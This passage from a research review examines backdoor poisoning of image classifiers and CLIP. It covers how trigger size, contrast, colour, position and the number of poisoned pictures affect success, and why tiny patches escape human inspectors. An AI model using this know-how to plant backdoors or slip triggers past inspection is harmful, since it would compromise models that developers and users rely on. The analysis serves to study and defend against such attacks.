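Here α is the trigger's strength in training, and A, B and C depend on the data, the training settings and the poisoning rate. If A, B and C all equal 1, the weight is 0.4 at a strength of 0.5, peaks at 0.5 at a strength of 1, and falls to about 0.24 at a strength of 4. But if the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time, its total effect is its strength times the weight. This product rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.94 over the same three strengths. The two papers are therefore compatible, because strengthening the trigger backfires only if the attacker has to use a weaker one later, for example when the size of a sticker on a real sign is limited.

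The same formula links strength to the number of poisoned pictures. When poisoning is rare, cutting the poisoning rate to a quarter roughly doubles the training strength at which the weight peaks. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, looked at the number directly, using a mathematical stand-in for very wide neural networks. If the poisoned pictures look almost identical to the network, m of them change its output in proportion to:

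m / (n × λ + m)

This is a simplified form, in which n is the size of the training set and λ is a setting that limits how closely the network fits its data. The effect grows steadily with the number of poisoned pictures at first, then levels off. If n × λ is 50, 10 poisoned pictures produce 17% of the maximum effect, 50 produce 50% and 500 produce 91%. With λ fixed, doubling the training set doubles the number of poisoned pictures needed for the same effect.

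None of this work gives the minimum number of poisoned images a network needs to learn a patch of a given size and contrast. Wang, Kundu and colleagues assume a fixed poisoning rate and leave open when an attack can still succeed as that rate approaches zero.

### Does this prove that a learnable patch must be visible?

The theories support only the narrower claim that a patch needs enough size and contrast combined, relative to the normal variation where it is placed. A patch can therefore be small if its contrast is high, or have low contrast if the background hardly varies.

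Liu and colleagues also make a more careful claim, that an attack both extremely faint and confined to a very small area would be very difficult to design because a network is unlikely to respond reliably to such a weak change. They knew of no attempt to design one. The matched filter result is consistent with this, since the small faint patch had a ratio of 0.5.

The broader claim is that people can notice any patch strong enough for a network to learn. Testing it would mean varying the patch's size and contrast, training a network at each setting and showing the same pictures to people. Of these steps, Liu and colleagues only showed pictures to people, while Wang, Kundu and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues varied the strength but did not test people. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that attacks that are harder to detect are also less robust, but it concerns methods for detecting and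 repairing backdoored models, so it provides little evidence about human sight.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Liu and colleagues say that the network has to learn the patch as a "robust feature". This could mean that the network recognises the patch reliably, whether it is on a truck or a cat. It could also mean, in the sense Ilyas and colleagues made familiar in 2019, that the feature still predicts the right label after an adversary has altered the picture, within set limits, to mislead the network. Liu and colleagues seem to draw on both meanings. They describe noise-based attacks as exploiting "unrobust" features, which fits the second, but the first is enough for their argument about learning patches.

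The matched filter shows that a faint global trigger can be reliable against random variation without being robust to an adversary. An adversary who can change each pixel by at most e can lower the filter's total by k²e, while the trigger contributes k²c. The adversary can therefore remove a share e/c of the signal, regardless of the trigger's size. Changes of 8 levels per pixel remove only about 4% of the signal from a patch with a contrast of 0.8, but they remove all of it from an 8-level trigger spread over the whole picture, even though that trigger had a ratio of 28 against random variation.

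Adversarial training tests this. It alters each training picture in whatever way most misleads the network, within a limit called the budget, and trains the network to give the original label anyway. Gao and colleagues trained networks this way on poisoned data. One version could change each pixel value by a limited number of levels. Another, called spatial adversarial training, moved pixels slightly. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a 3 by 3 checkerboard patch and for a blended cartoon.

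| Training | Patch | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 98.5% |
| Limited change to each pixel value | 100% at 12 levels, near 0% at 16 | 4.6% at 4 levels |
| Small movements of pixels | 3.0% | about 80% |

As the arithmetic suggests, limited changes to pixel values stopped the global trigger much more easily than the patch. But both attacks failed at smaller budgets than the arithmetic predicts. The patch attack collapsed at a budget of 16 levels, which is tiny beside the contrast of a black-and-white checkerboard. Clean accuracy had also dropped to about 70% by then, so the network was learning less in general. Four levels stopped the blended picture, although blending changed pixel values by about 24 levels on average in Liu and colleagues' version of that attack.

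Moving pixels probably works against patches because it distorts their pattern, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Random movements were much less effective, leaving the patch with a success rate of 45% at a similar clean accuracy of about 84%.

Below 16 levels, larger budgets made the patch attack more successful. One likely reason is that adversarial training spoils the faint clues that the network would otherwise use to recognise birds, so it relies more on the patch. The patched pictures in this test had correct labels, as in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, so the network could learn the label from those clues instead of the patch.

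Weng and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarial training can make backdoors worse. Gao and colleagues call that finding incomplete because the effect depends on the perturbation budget and the type of perturbation. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) nevertheless summarizes five papers, some more recent, as generally finding that models hardened against certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

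Gao and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training, with a budget of only 2 levels for pixel values. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, clean accuracy dropped by almost 20 points.

Granziol found a similar tradeoff with a related method, which penalises a network when small changes to a picture have a large effect on its loss. He proved that the penalty weakens the poison but also leaves the network less able to fit its data. In his experiments with a small L-shaped trigger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty made the attack less successful and always lowered accuracy. The penalty closely resembles adversarial training with a limit on the total squared change, a version that Gao and colleagues found did poorly against patches.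 The results may differ partly because Granziol's poisoned pictures had wrong labels, while the patched pictures in Gao and colleagues' test had correct ones.

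## How do size, colour, position and poisoning rate change the attack's success?

In theory, a network can learn a patch only if the patch's size and contrast together are great enough. To find out how great, researchers have trained networks on many different patches. In the largest of these experiments, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023, *SoK*) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers, 10,800 of them with square patches.

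The experiments varied the patch's size, colour and position, and the poisoning rate, which ranged from 0.5% to 2%. The patch was black, white or medium green, and it sat in one of the four corners or in the middle. The experiments used four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and three datasets (the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs). Each experiment was repeated five times because training involves chance.

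The patches were 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the picture. Abad and colleagues enlarged the pictures to suit the networks, so the same percentage gives a different number of pixels in each dataset.

| Width of the patch | MNIST (64 pixels wide) | CIFAR-10 (128) | TinyImageNet (224) | Share of the picture's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.6 pixels | 5.1 | 9.0 | 0.16% |
| 6% | 3.8 pixels | 7.7 | 13.4 | 0.36% |
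| 8% | 5.1 pixels | 10.2 | 17.9 | 0.64% |

They do not say whether they stamped the patches before or after enlarging the pictures. Their largest patch, at 8% of the picture's width, would be about 2.6 pixels wide on an original 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture, which is smaller than the 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 patches that other researchers often use.

They started with networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and kept most of the weights fixed, or "frozen". In three of the four networks, they trained only the last layer and the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. This is a form of transfer learning, which is popular because it needs less data and computing power than training from scratch.

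### A slightly larger patch can make the difference

On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, enlarging a black patch in the bottom right corner from 6% to 8% of the picture's width raised the attack's success rate on ResNet from 40% to over 90%. A larger patch in the top right corner raised the rate on GoogLeNet from about 10% to over 80%. A rate of 10% means the attack failed completely, because Abad and colleagues count pictures that already belong to the target class as successes.

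Going from 6% to 8% makes the patch only a third wider. In the matched filter model, that would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a third, so a fairly small improvement in the signal can be the difference between a failed attack and a successful one.

Poisoning more pictures greatly increased the success rate with some 4% patches but made little difference with 8% patches. Abad and colleagues concluded that patch size matters more than the poisoning rate. Their comparison is reasonably fair, since the patch's area and the poisoning rate both varied by a factor of four, but the conclusion holds only for the ranges they tested.

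### Colour and position

Black patches mostly failed in the corners of MNIST images, while white ones worked. The corners are already black, so a black patch there changes almost nothing.

Brightness contrast does not explain all the colour results. On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet learned small white patches much better than small black ones. With a 4% patch and 0.5% poisoning, the attack's success rate was about 10% for a black patch in one corner and almost 90% for a white patch in another. The average CIFAR-10 pixel is about halfway between black and white, so the two colours should stand out about equally.

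On TinyImageNet, the green patch worked best, although its brightness was far from both extremes. Perhaps its colour made it stand out, since the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, and a pixel with much more green than red or blue is unusual. But colour does not always help, since the coloured whole-picture pattern that Yang and colleagues computed did far worse than their grey one.

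The best position also depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches below 8% worked better in a corner than in the middle, where they overlap the digit or object. At 8%, position hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, patches worked in the middle but mostly had success rates near 0% in the corners, although a green 8% patch reached up to 40% there.

Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre. That could explain why a patch in the middle works better there than in the other datasets, but not why the corners work so badly.

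Larger patches may work almost anywhere in an image. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports successful attacks on a vision-language model using patches 15 to 30 pixels wide, placed in the corners, in the middle and at random positions.

### Frozen and fully trained networks

Tajalli and colleagues, whose team includes two researchers from the 2023 study, had much more success with BadNets patches in 2026. They trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on four datasets, including Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The table's last row gives the approximate number of poisoned pictures at the lower poisoning rate.

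| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 5% poisoning | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Success at 0.3% poisoning | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Poisoned pictures at 0.3% | 150 | 150 | 300 | 30 |

The attack also succeeded every time on two other networks, VGG16 and the transformer ViT-Small, with 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with different random starting points, the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point.

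These results look very different from those of 2023. TinyImageNet patches placed in the corners mostly failed at poisoning rates of up to 2%, while another patch succeeded 94% of the time at 0.3%. The poisoning rate can't explain the gap, because the more successful attack had the lower rate.

Freezing could explain much of it. A frozen network can detect only the patterns it learned from ImageNet photographs, such as edges and textures. Training the last layer can reweight those detectors but cannot create new ones, so if none of them responds clearly to the patch, the last layer has almost nothing to connect to the target label. A network trained from scratch can develop its own filter for the patch, as Gu and colleagues saw in their digit classifiers.

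Frozen networks can also weaken the patch's signal. ResNet-152 reduces a 224 by 224 picture to a 7 by 7 grid of cells and averages them before the last layer. If a corner patch mainly affected one cell, the average would move by only 1/49 of that cell's change. With a 128 by 128 picture, the grid is 4 by 4, and the average would move by 1/16. This may be one reason corner patches did worse on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

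The most direct evidence comes from AlexNet. When Abad and colleagues trained only its last layer, as they had with the other networks, the attack's success rate was close to 0%. They then unfroze the weights step by step, working back from the output, and the attack began to work once they were training the whole classifier block (the last three layers with weights). Even so, AlexNet remained the hardest of the four networks to backdoor. They suspect, but aren't sure, that this is partly because of its dropout layers, which randomly switch off some signals during training.

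Abad and colleagues concluded that backdoors are easier to plant when a network learns from scratch. But they did not repeat the full set of experiments that way, and the two studies differ in other ways. Tajalli and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 20. They don't give the width of their patch, but the total change they report on CIFAR-10 is consistent with a 3 by 3 pixel square. That would be about 9% of the picture's width, slightly more than any patch in the 2023 study. Widening the patch from 6% to 8% could more than double the success rate, so the extra width may have helped too. Training the same patch on frozen and unfrozen versions of the same network would show how much each factor contributes.

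### How many poisoned pictures does an attacker need?

On CIFAR-10, a few dozen poisoned pictures are enough for a standard patch. Turner and colleagues needed about 75, or 0.15% of the training set, for a very successful attack. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports a success rate of 91.8% with 50 poisoned pictures and 98.4% with 500. Its method favours pictures near the boundary between classes instead of selecting them at random, so these figures may not apply to an ordinary attack.

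Patches need less poisoning than many triggers that are harder to see. In Abad and colleagues' transfer-learning tests at 2% poisoning, BadNets patches reached up to 99% success, compared with up to 90% for SSBA, which hides a slightly different faint pattern in each picture, and up to 59% for WaNet, which warps the picture. At 0.5% poisoning, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. Tajalli and colleagues likewise set WaNet's lower poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 at 2% instead of 0.3%, because networks have trouble learning such global triggers from so few examples. An attacker who can alter only a few pictures therefore has a reason to use a conspicuous patch.

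The ResNet18 table gives mixed evidence on whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned pictures or a certain share of the dataset. Imagenette had by far the fewest poisoned pictures and the lowest success rate, but TinyImageNet had twice as many poisoned pictures as CIFAR-10 and a lower success rate.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) tested several poisoning attacks on training sets ranging from 500 to 50,000 pictures, with 1% of the pictures poisoned each time. As the training set grew, some attacks became more successful and others less so. The paper concludes that researchers cannot compare attacks fairly if they report only the percentage of poisoned data.

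*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) instead fixed the number of poisoned pictures and varied the size of the dataset, using models that learn by matching pictures to captions. With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack worked equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75, it still worked at 1 million but weakened at 2 million and 3 million. These results could mean that 300 poisoned pictures are enough for a dataset of any size, but they would fit equally well if the attack needed a minimum share of poisoned pictures, somewhere between about 0.004% (75 in 2 million) and 0.01% (300 in 3 million).

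### Patches from 1 to 96 pixels wide

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of sizes. Behavioural cloning trains a system to copy recorded actions. Here the system learned to drive in a simple car-racing game, choosing one of five actions for each 96-by-96-pixel frame.

Researchers put a square in the top left corner of some frames in which the recorded driver had pressed the accelerator. They left the recorded actions correct, so this was clean-label poisoning. They then measured how often the trained system accelerated when the square was present. Without a backdoor, the system accelerated about 31% of the time.

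With 5% of the accelerator frames poisoned (2.31% of all the training data), a red 3 by 3 pixel square made the system accelerate 96% of the time. Across squares from 1 pixel wide to the full frame width of 96, the effect rose quickly at small sizes and levelled off at around 5 by 5 pixels, about 5% of the frame's width and 0.27% of its area. Poisoning 20% of the accelerator frames gave the same pattern.

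Contrast also affected the attack's success. A 3 by 3 square of grey-level noise, with values spread around the middle of the range, worked 80% of the time at the lower poisoning rate. Poisoning 20% to 25% of the accelerator frames made it almost as reliable as the red square, so extra examples can make up for lower contrast. In a separate comparison, brightening the 3 by 3 area by 40 levels worked 88% of the time. The game's frames consist mostly of flat colours, so even a modest change stands out more than it would in a photograph.

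The attack's success with correct labels is surprising, because Turner and colleagues had found that simply stamping a patch on correctly labelled pictures did not work. Perhaps the driving frames are more ambiguous than pictures of birds. If steering and accelerating are both reasonable in a given frame, a patch would do more to help the network predict the label.

Kalra and colleagues suggest that the share of poisoned frames may matter more than the size of the patch, while Abad and colleagues concluded the opposite. Both results make sense if each factor stops mattering once there is enough of it. Most of the squares in the racing game were already larger than the attack needed, so enlarging them had no effect. Abad and colleagues' 2023 study used only small patches, and its networks had little ability to adapt to them.

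A larger patch can weaken the attack. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) attacks models that sort photographs into groups without using labels. Triggered pictures reduced the sorting accuracy to 82.9% with a 40 by 40 patch, 73.3% with a 50 by 50 patch and 79.4% with a 60 by 60 patch. A very large patch may cover so much of the picture that it interferes with the association the attacker wants, but three sizes are too few to establish the best size.

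### Moving the patch after training

A patch can also stop working if the attacker moves it at test time. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner and 25% poisoning. The attack worked every time with the square in its original place, but the success rate fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels.

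Later layers of a convolutional network can learn where a pattern appears as well as what it looks like. If the square is always in the same corner during training, the network isn't trained to recognise it elsewhere, even though its filters should be able to find the square anywhere.

The way Li and colleagues prepared the data probably made their networks more sensitive. Developers often shift training pictures by a few pixels at random so that a network learns to handle such shifts. Li and colleagues did this before adding the square, so the square stayed in exactly the same place. An attacker who can only slip pictures into somebody else's dataset has to add the patch earlier, so the developer's random shifts would move it too.

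Flipping a test picture from left to right reduced the ordinary attack's success from 100% to about 1%. Randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned pictures during training removed this sensitivity, and the attack then succeeded on 100% of flipped test pictures. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* likewise reports that extra poisoned pictures helped far more when the patch appeared at random positions than when it stayed in one corner.

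Darkening the square's grey pixels at test time quickly weakened the attack, but brightening them did not weaken it. One would expect this from a detector that responds once the signal is strong enough. Patch size can also matter. *DETOUR* (2026) attacks systems that locate objects in pictures, and its backdoor worked poorly with patch sizes that the system had not seen in training.

### Single pixels and the search for a minimum size

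BadNets succeeded with a single-pixel trigger, so an attack does not always need a larger one, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Gu and colleagues placed the pixel in a corner that was always dark, and they controlled the training, so they could adjust its settings when an attack failed at first. They also poisoned many pictures, and the smallest share for which they report success is 10%.

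A single-pixel trigger can work in photographs too. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 backdoor whose trigger changes one pixel by 75 levels out of 255. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses the same kind of trigger on German traffic signs, with the poisoning rate set just high enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time.

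The simple matched filter predicts that this will fail, because changing a pixel by 75 levels gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.2 when the standard deviation is 0.25. But if neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, subtracting a neighbour from the altered pixel raises the ratio to 2.6, and a network can compare the pixel with several neighbours at once.

The same trigger failed on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size, even with about 2% poisoning. On TinyImageNet, Imagenette and a face dataset, the networks in that 2023 study learned only the BadNets patch, not the smaller or simpler triggers. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), however, a square patch of random pixels had only middling success on CIFAR-10, even at impractically high poisoning rates, while a wave pattern worked very well at 2%.

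A patch fails below a certain size, but that size depends on the pictures, how much of the network the developer trains and how many poisoned examples the training data contains. One pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture and a 3 by 3 square in a racing-game frame both cover about 0.1% of the image, and networks learned both. The largest corner patches on TinyImageNet covered more than six times that share but mostly failed with frozen networks.

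## Why can a tiny patch on a large image escape notice?

Liu and colleagues called patches the least stealthy triggers, but made an exception for ImageNet photographs. Students who had seen three clean samples caught the BadNets and TrojanNet squares less often on these photographs than on small pictures. Liu and colleagues thought this was because the squares were tiny and the photographs large.

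### The same square on a larger picture

A patch of 4 by 4 pixels covers 1.56% of a 32 by 32 image but only 0.03% of a 224 by 224 image, which has 49 times as many pixels.

Similarity scores improve when the same square covers a smaller share of the picture. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the square changes every value it covers by 0.8, which gives a squared change of 0.64. On the small picture, the mean squared error is 0.64 × 16 / 1,024 = 0.01, which gives a PSNR of 20 decibels. On the large one, the error is 0.64 × 16 / 50,176, or about 0.0002, and the PSNR rises to about 37 decibels. Seven of the nine noise-based evasion attacks that Liu and colleagues scored did worse than that. The square is no fainter on the large picture, but the PSNR is higher because the error is averaged over many more unchanged pixels.

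Measured PSNR values follow this arithmetic closely. Tajalli and colleagues tested DFBA, an attack that plants a backdoor by editing a trained network's weights and needs no training data. Its trigger is a patch that stays the same size on every dataset. The table compares DFBA's measured PSNR with the values predicted from the CIFAR-10 figure and image size.

| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
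|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the pictures, in pixels | 32 | 64 | 80 |
| DFBA patch, measured | 25.3 dB | 31.3 dB | 33.1 dB |
| DFBA patch, predicted | – | 31.3 dB | 33.3 dB |
| BadNets patch, measured | 25.8 dB | 26.5 dB | 26.0 dB |

Imagenette consists of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but Tajalli and colleagues shrank them to 80 by 80 pixels. At 224 by 224, the same patch should score about 42 decibels. The DFBA patch's LPIPS distance from the original did not improve on the larger pictures, though. It was 0.0017 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0021 on Imagenette.

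The BadNets patch's PSNR barely improved on larger images. The total change it made to the image grew nearly as fast as the image's area, so the researchers seem to have enlarged the patch along with the image. A "BadNets patch on larger images" can therefore mean a patch that scales with the image or one of fixed size, and only the fixed-size patch covers a smaller share of the image as the image grows.

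The size of the square that the students saw on the ImageNet pictures is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe both squares as 4 by 4 and give no other size for ImageNet. They also report that each square changed 1.5% of the pixels, averaged over the six datasets. If the pictures in the other five datasets were all 32 pixels wide and the ImageNet square was 4 pixels wide, the average would be 1.3%. Smaller digit pictures in some of the datasets would bring the average closer to 1.5%. So would a larger square on ImageNet, but then its small area could not be the whole reason that students missed it.

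### What the students saw on their screens

The questionnaires showed the pictures at different magnifications. Liu and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to 200 by 200 pixels, but enlarged the small pictures "to 4× the original size" and added a white border to fill the same frame. The phrase could mean four times the width or four times the area. The table gives figures for a 4 by 4 square under both readings, in screen pixels.

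| | Small picture, four times as wide | Small picture, four times the area | ImageNet photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the picture | 128 | 64 | 200 |
| Width of the square | 16 | 8 | 3.6 |
| Area of the square | 256 | 64 | 13 |

The square looked 20 times larger in area on the small pictures than on ImageNet under the first reading, and five times larger under the second. The first reading seems more likely, since a 64-pixel picture would have left most of the frame empty.

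The comparison therefore mixes two effects, the square's share of the picture and its size on the screen. Separating them would require enlarging the photographs as well. At four times its width, a 224-pixel photograph would be 896 pixels wide, and the square in its corner would be 16 pixels wide, as on the small pictures. Students might then have noticed the square much more often.

Even at 3.6 pixels wide, the square was large enough to see. On a screen with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, it would be about 0.9 mm across, and a person with normal eyesight can see details as small as about 0.15 mm from half a metre away. Students who missed the square were probably looking at the middle of the photograph or mistook it for part of the scene.

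The exception is still useful to an attacker, because people usually view photographs at roughly this size, and the square looks even smaller in a folder of thumbnails. But the advantage disappears once an inspector zooms in on the corner that contains the patch.

Two other features of the study weaken the comparison a little. If the questionnaires drew evenly on the attacks and datasets, the detection rate for one attack on one dataset is based on only about 70 judgements, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 12 points in either direction. The students were also less suspicious of ImageNet photographs, even clean ones, which could account for a few points of the difference.

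### Busy pictures

A large photograph also has more places to put a small square and more detail to obscure it. A 224 by 224 picture has room for 3,136 separate 4 by 4 squares, while a 32 by 32 picture has room for 64. A street scene may contain hundreds of small, high-contrast details, such as glints, leaf edges and lettering. Most of them blur away when the scene is shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so a sharp black-and-white square stands out more.

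But Liu and colleagues' evidence that busy pictures hide an attack mostly concerns faint noise. Their example of an attack that people struggle to see is a noise-based evasion attack on ImageNet, not a patch. A patch that is always in the same corner will also cover plain backgrounds in some photographs, and an inspector needs to notice it only a few times to become suspicious.

The mug patch was also harder to spot on ImageNet, although Liu and colleagues did not mention it when they stated the exception. It changed nearly 14% of the pixels on average, far more than the squares. Perhaps a mug looks more natural in a photograph than beside a computer-drawn digit.

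### Does a detector need pixels or a share of the picture?

A patch that people miss is useful to an attacker only if the network still learns it. In the matched filter model, a patch's signal-to-noise ratio depends on its width in pixels, its contrast and the natural variation around it, but not on the size of the whole image. A 4 by 4 square should therefore be about as easy to learn on a photograph as on a thumbnail, even if the share of the image it covers is only 1/49 as large.

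A larger picture offers more places where ordinary detail can resemble the patch. A filter that slides across a 224 by 224 picture checks about 50,000 positions, compared with about 1,000 on a 32 by 32 picture. With the same contrast of 0.8 and natural variation of 0.25 as before, a 2 by 2 patch has a ratio of 6.4. If the detector responds at half the patch's full signal, it gives a false alarm at about 0.07% of positions, or about 34 times in every large picture. A 4 by 4 patch has a ratio of 12.8, and its detector would give about one false alarm in every 260,000 large pictures.

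On a larger picture, a patch must be slightly wider for the detector to find it. To limit false alarms to one picture in a thousand, the patch needs a ratio of about 9.5 on a 32 by 32 picture and 11 on a 224 by 224 one. At the same contrast, the patch must be about 15% wider on the larger picture, which is seven times as wide.

### Resizing, cropping and averaging

Developers process large photographs in ways that can damage a small patch before the network has a chance to learn it.

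Many photographs from the web are larger than the network's input, so the developer shrinks them. Shrinking a photograph from 1,000 pixels wide to 224 would leave a 4-pixel square less than one pixel wide. To be 4 pixels wide after shrinking, a square must be about 18 pixels wide in the original photograph, which is the size a person inspecting that photograph sees. Shrinking damages fine patterns most. For example, halving a picture's width replaces each 2 by 2 block with its average, which turns a checkerboard of single black and white pixels into plain grey.

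Cropping can remove the patch. If the developer cuts a random 224 by 224 square out of each 256 by 256 picture, the square has 33 possible positions in each direction. A patch in the corner therefore survives whole in only one crop out of 1,089, and at least part of a 4 by 4 pixel patch there survives in about 1.5% of crops. A patch near the middle always survives, but people are more likely to look there. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) kept its patches out of the outer quarter of the picture on all four sides, where crops would often cut them off.

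Cropping matters even more in self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabeled pictures. Many methods take two random crops of each picture and train the network to represent them alike. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues found in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) that their attack failed if the patch was visible in only one of the two crops. If each crop independently had a 50% chance of including the patch, only a quarter of the pairs would help the attacker.

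A ResNet then averages the 49 cells of its final feature map, which dilutes the signal from a small patch and may be partly why corner patches failed on TinyImageNet. But most of the weights in those networks were frozen. If all the weights are trained, a network can learn to respond 49 times as strongly to the patch, because its responses have no fixed upper limit.

### TrojanNet brings its own detector

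TrojanNet, one of the two exceptions, avoids all these difficulties. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) left the victim's classifier unchanged and attached a second network with only a few dozen neurons. This small network receives only the 16 pixels of one fixed 4 by 4 region, so the size of the rest of the image doesn't affect it.

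Each trigger is a pattern of 11 white and 5 black pixels. There are 4,368 ways to arrange them, enough to give every ImageNet class its own trigger. Tang and colleagues trained the small network to recognise these patterns and to output only zeros for anything else, including random pieces of ImageNet photographs.

A final step combines the two networks' outputs, weighting the small network by 0.7 and the original classifier by 0.3. If the trigger is present and the small network is fully confident, it adds 0.7 to the score of the attacker's class, while the original classifier can add at most 0.3 to any other class. If the trigger is absent, the small network contributes nothing and the original classifier determines the prediction.

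The attack succeeded every time for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The trigger covered less than 0.02% of each 299-by-299-pixel image. This shows that a computer can recognise a tiny patch on a large image, but not that an ordinary classifier would learn one from poisoned images. Tang and colleagues did not run BadNets on ImageNet for comparison because retraining would have taken too long.

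Tang and colleagues found that TrojanNet also worked only when the trigger was near the chosen position, so they had to add another network to search the picture for it. BadNets had the same weakness on 224 by 224 photographs of faces, where moving the patch could reduce its success rate from 98.4% to zero.

DFBA succeeded every time on all four datasets in the study by Tajalli and colleagues. But the attacker writes the patch detector into the network's weights, so these results don't show whether a network can learn the patch from examples.

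### The smallest patch that CLIP learned

The most direct evidence comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, which varied the width of a checkerboard patch on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The paper tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The training set had 3 million captioned photographs, and 75 of them carried the patch, a poisoning rate of 0.0025%.

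The attack failed with patches of 2 by 2 pixels and began to work at 4 by 4. It worked significantly better at 16 by 16, but larger patches brought no clear gain, and 32 by 32 may have been slightly worse.

For these results, the researchers measured how similarly a model represents two unrelated pictures that both carry the patch. Measuring attack success rates would have required training far more models. They compared this similarity with that of ordinary pairs, relative to how much ordinary pairs vary, and trained eight models for each size. The more similar CLIP's representations of two pictures are, the more likely it is to give them the same label, so the measure tracks attack success. But it doesn't show what percentage of photographs CLIP would assign to the target class because of a 4 by 4 patch.

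The matched filter model also puts the boundary between the 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 patches. Among 3 million photographs, a detector for the 4 by 4 patch would raise about 11 false alarms, against 75 real patches. A detector for the 2 by 2 patch would raise dozens in every photograph. The close agreement is partly luck, since the model's contrast and variation are round numbers chosen for convenience. The patch was also always in the same corner, which gave the network another clue.

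The patch's fixed position mattered when there were few poisoned images. With 75 poisoned images and a 16 by 16 patch, the similarity score was 2.5 when the patch was always in the upper left corner and almost zero when its position was random.

Model size also mattered. Models with 1 million adjustable weights never learned the backdoor. Those with 5 million ranged from hardly learning it to learning it fully, with scores from 0.3 to 5.4. Those with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Current models are much larger, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to protect them.

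### Other patches on full-size photographs

Most other experiments on large photographs used much bigger patches. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) say that commonly used triggers cover about 2% to 5% of the picture. They attacked ViT-Base, a transformer, and trained only its last layer. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet and gave each of the 1,000 classes a different patch.

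The table sets these results beside those for CLIP. The shares assume 224 by 224 pictures.

| | Patch | Share of the picture | Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4 × 4 | 0.03% | 75 (0.0025%) | begins to work; no rate |
| CLIP | 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 300 (0.01%) | about 50% |
| Subramanya and colleagues | 30 × 30 | 1.8% | 600 (0.05%) | 69.6% |
| Schneider and colleagues, random patterns | 1,920 pixels | 3.8% | 8,000 (0.62%) | 100% |
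| Saha and colleagues | 50 × 50 | 5.0% | about 650 (0.5%) | about 9% to 20% |

The experiments differ in much besides patch size, so a larger patch did not always bring a higher success rate. Saha and colleagues had the largest patch and the lowest success rates. They placed it at random positions on photographs of Rottweilers and gave the network no labels. With two training methods, the resulting classifiers mislabelled 458 and 966 of roughly 5,000 patched test pictures as "Rottweiler", compared with about 30 for unpoisoned classifiers. With a third method, the attack had no effect.

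Schneider and colleagues faced a different difficulty because each class had its own patch, so 8,000 poisoned images included only eight examples of each patch. Random patterns worked 2.1% of the time with five examples of each and 0.1% with two. When similar classes had similar patterns, so that learning one helped with the others, the patterns worked 80.1% of the time with only two examples of each.

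The network learned the random patterns only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to memorise its training pictures, so a developer who stopped earlier would have avoided the backdoor. But it learned them even though the patches sat in the top left of the pictures and the training used random crops, so cropping does not reliably prevent an attack with patches this large.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) also finds that CLIP learns patches more easily than global triggers. It reports a success rate of 100% for a patch, 83.8% for WaNet's warping and 75.9% for a blended picture.

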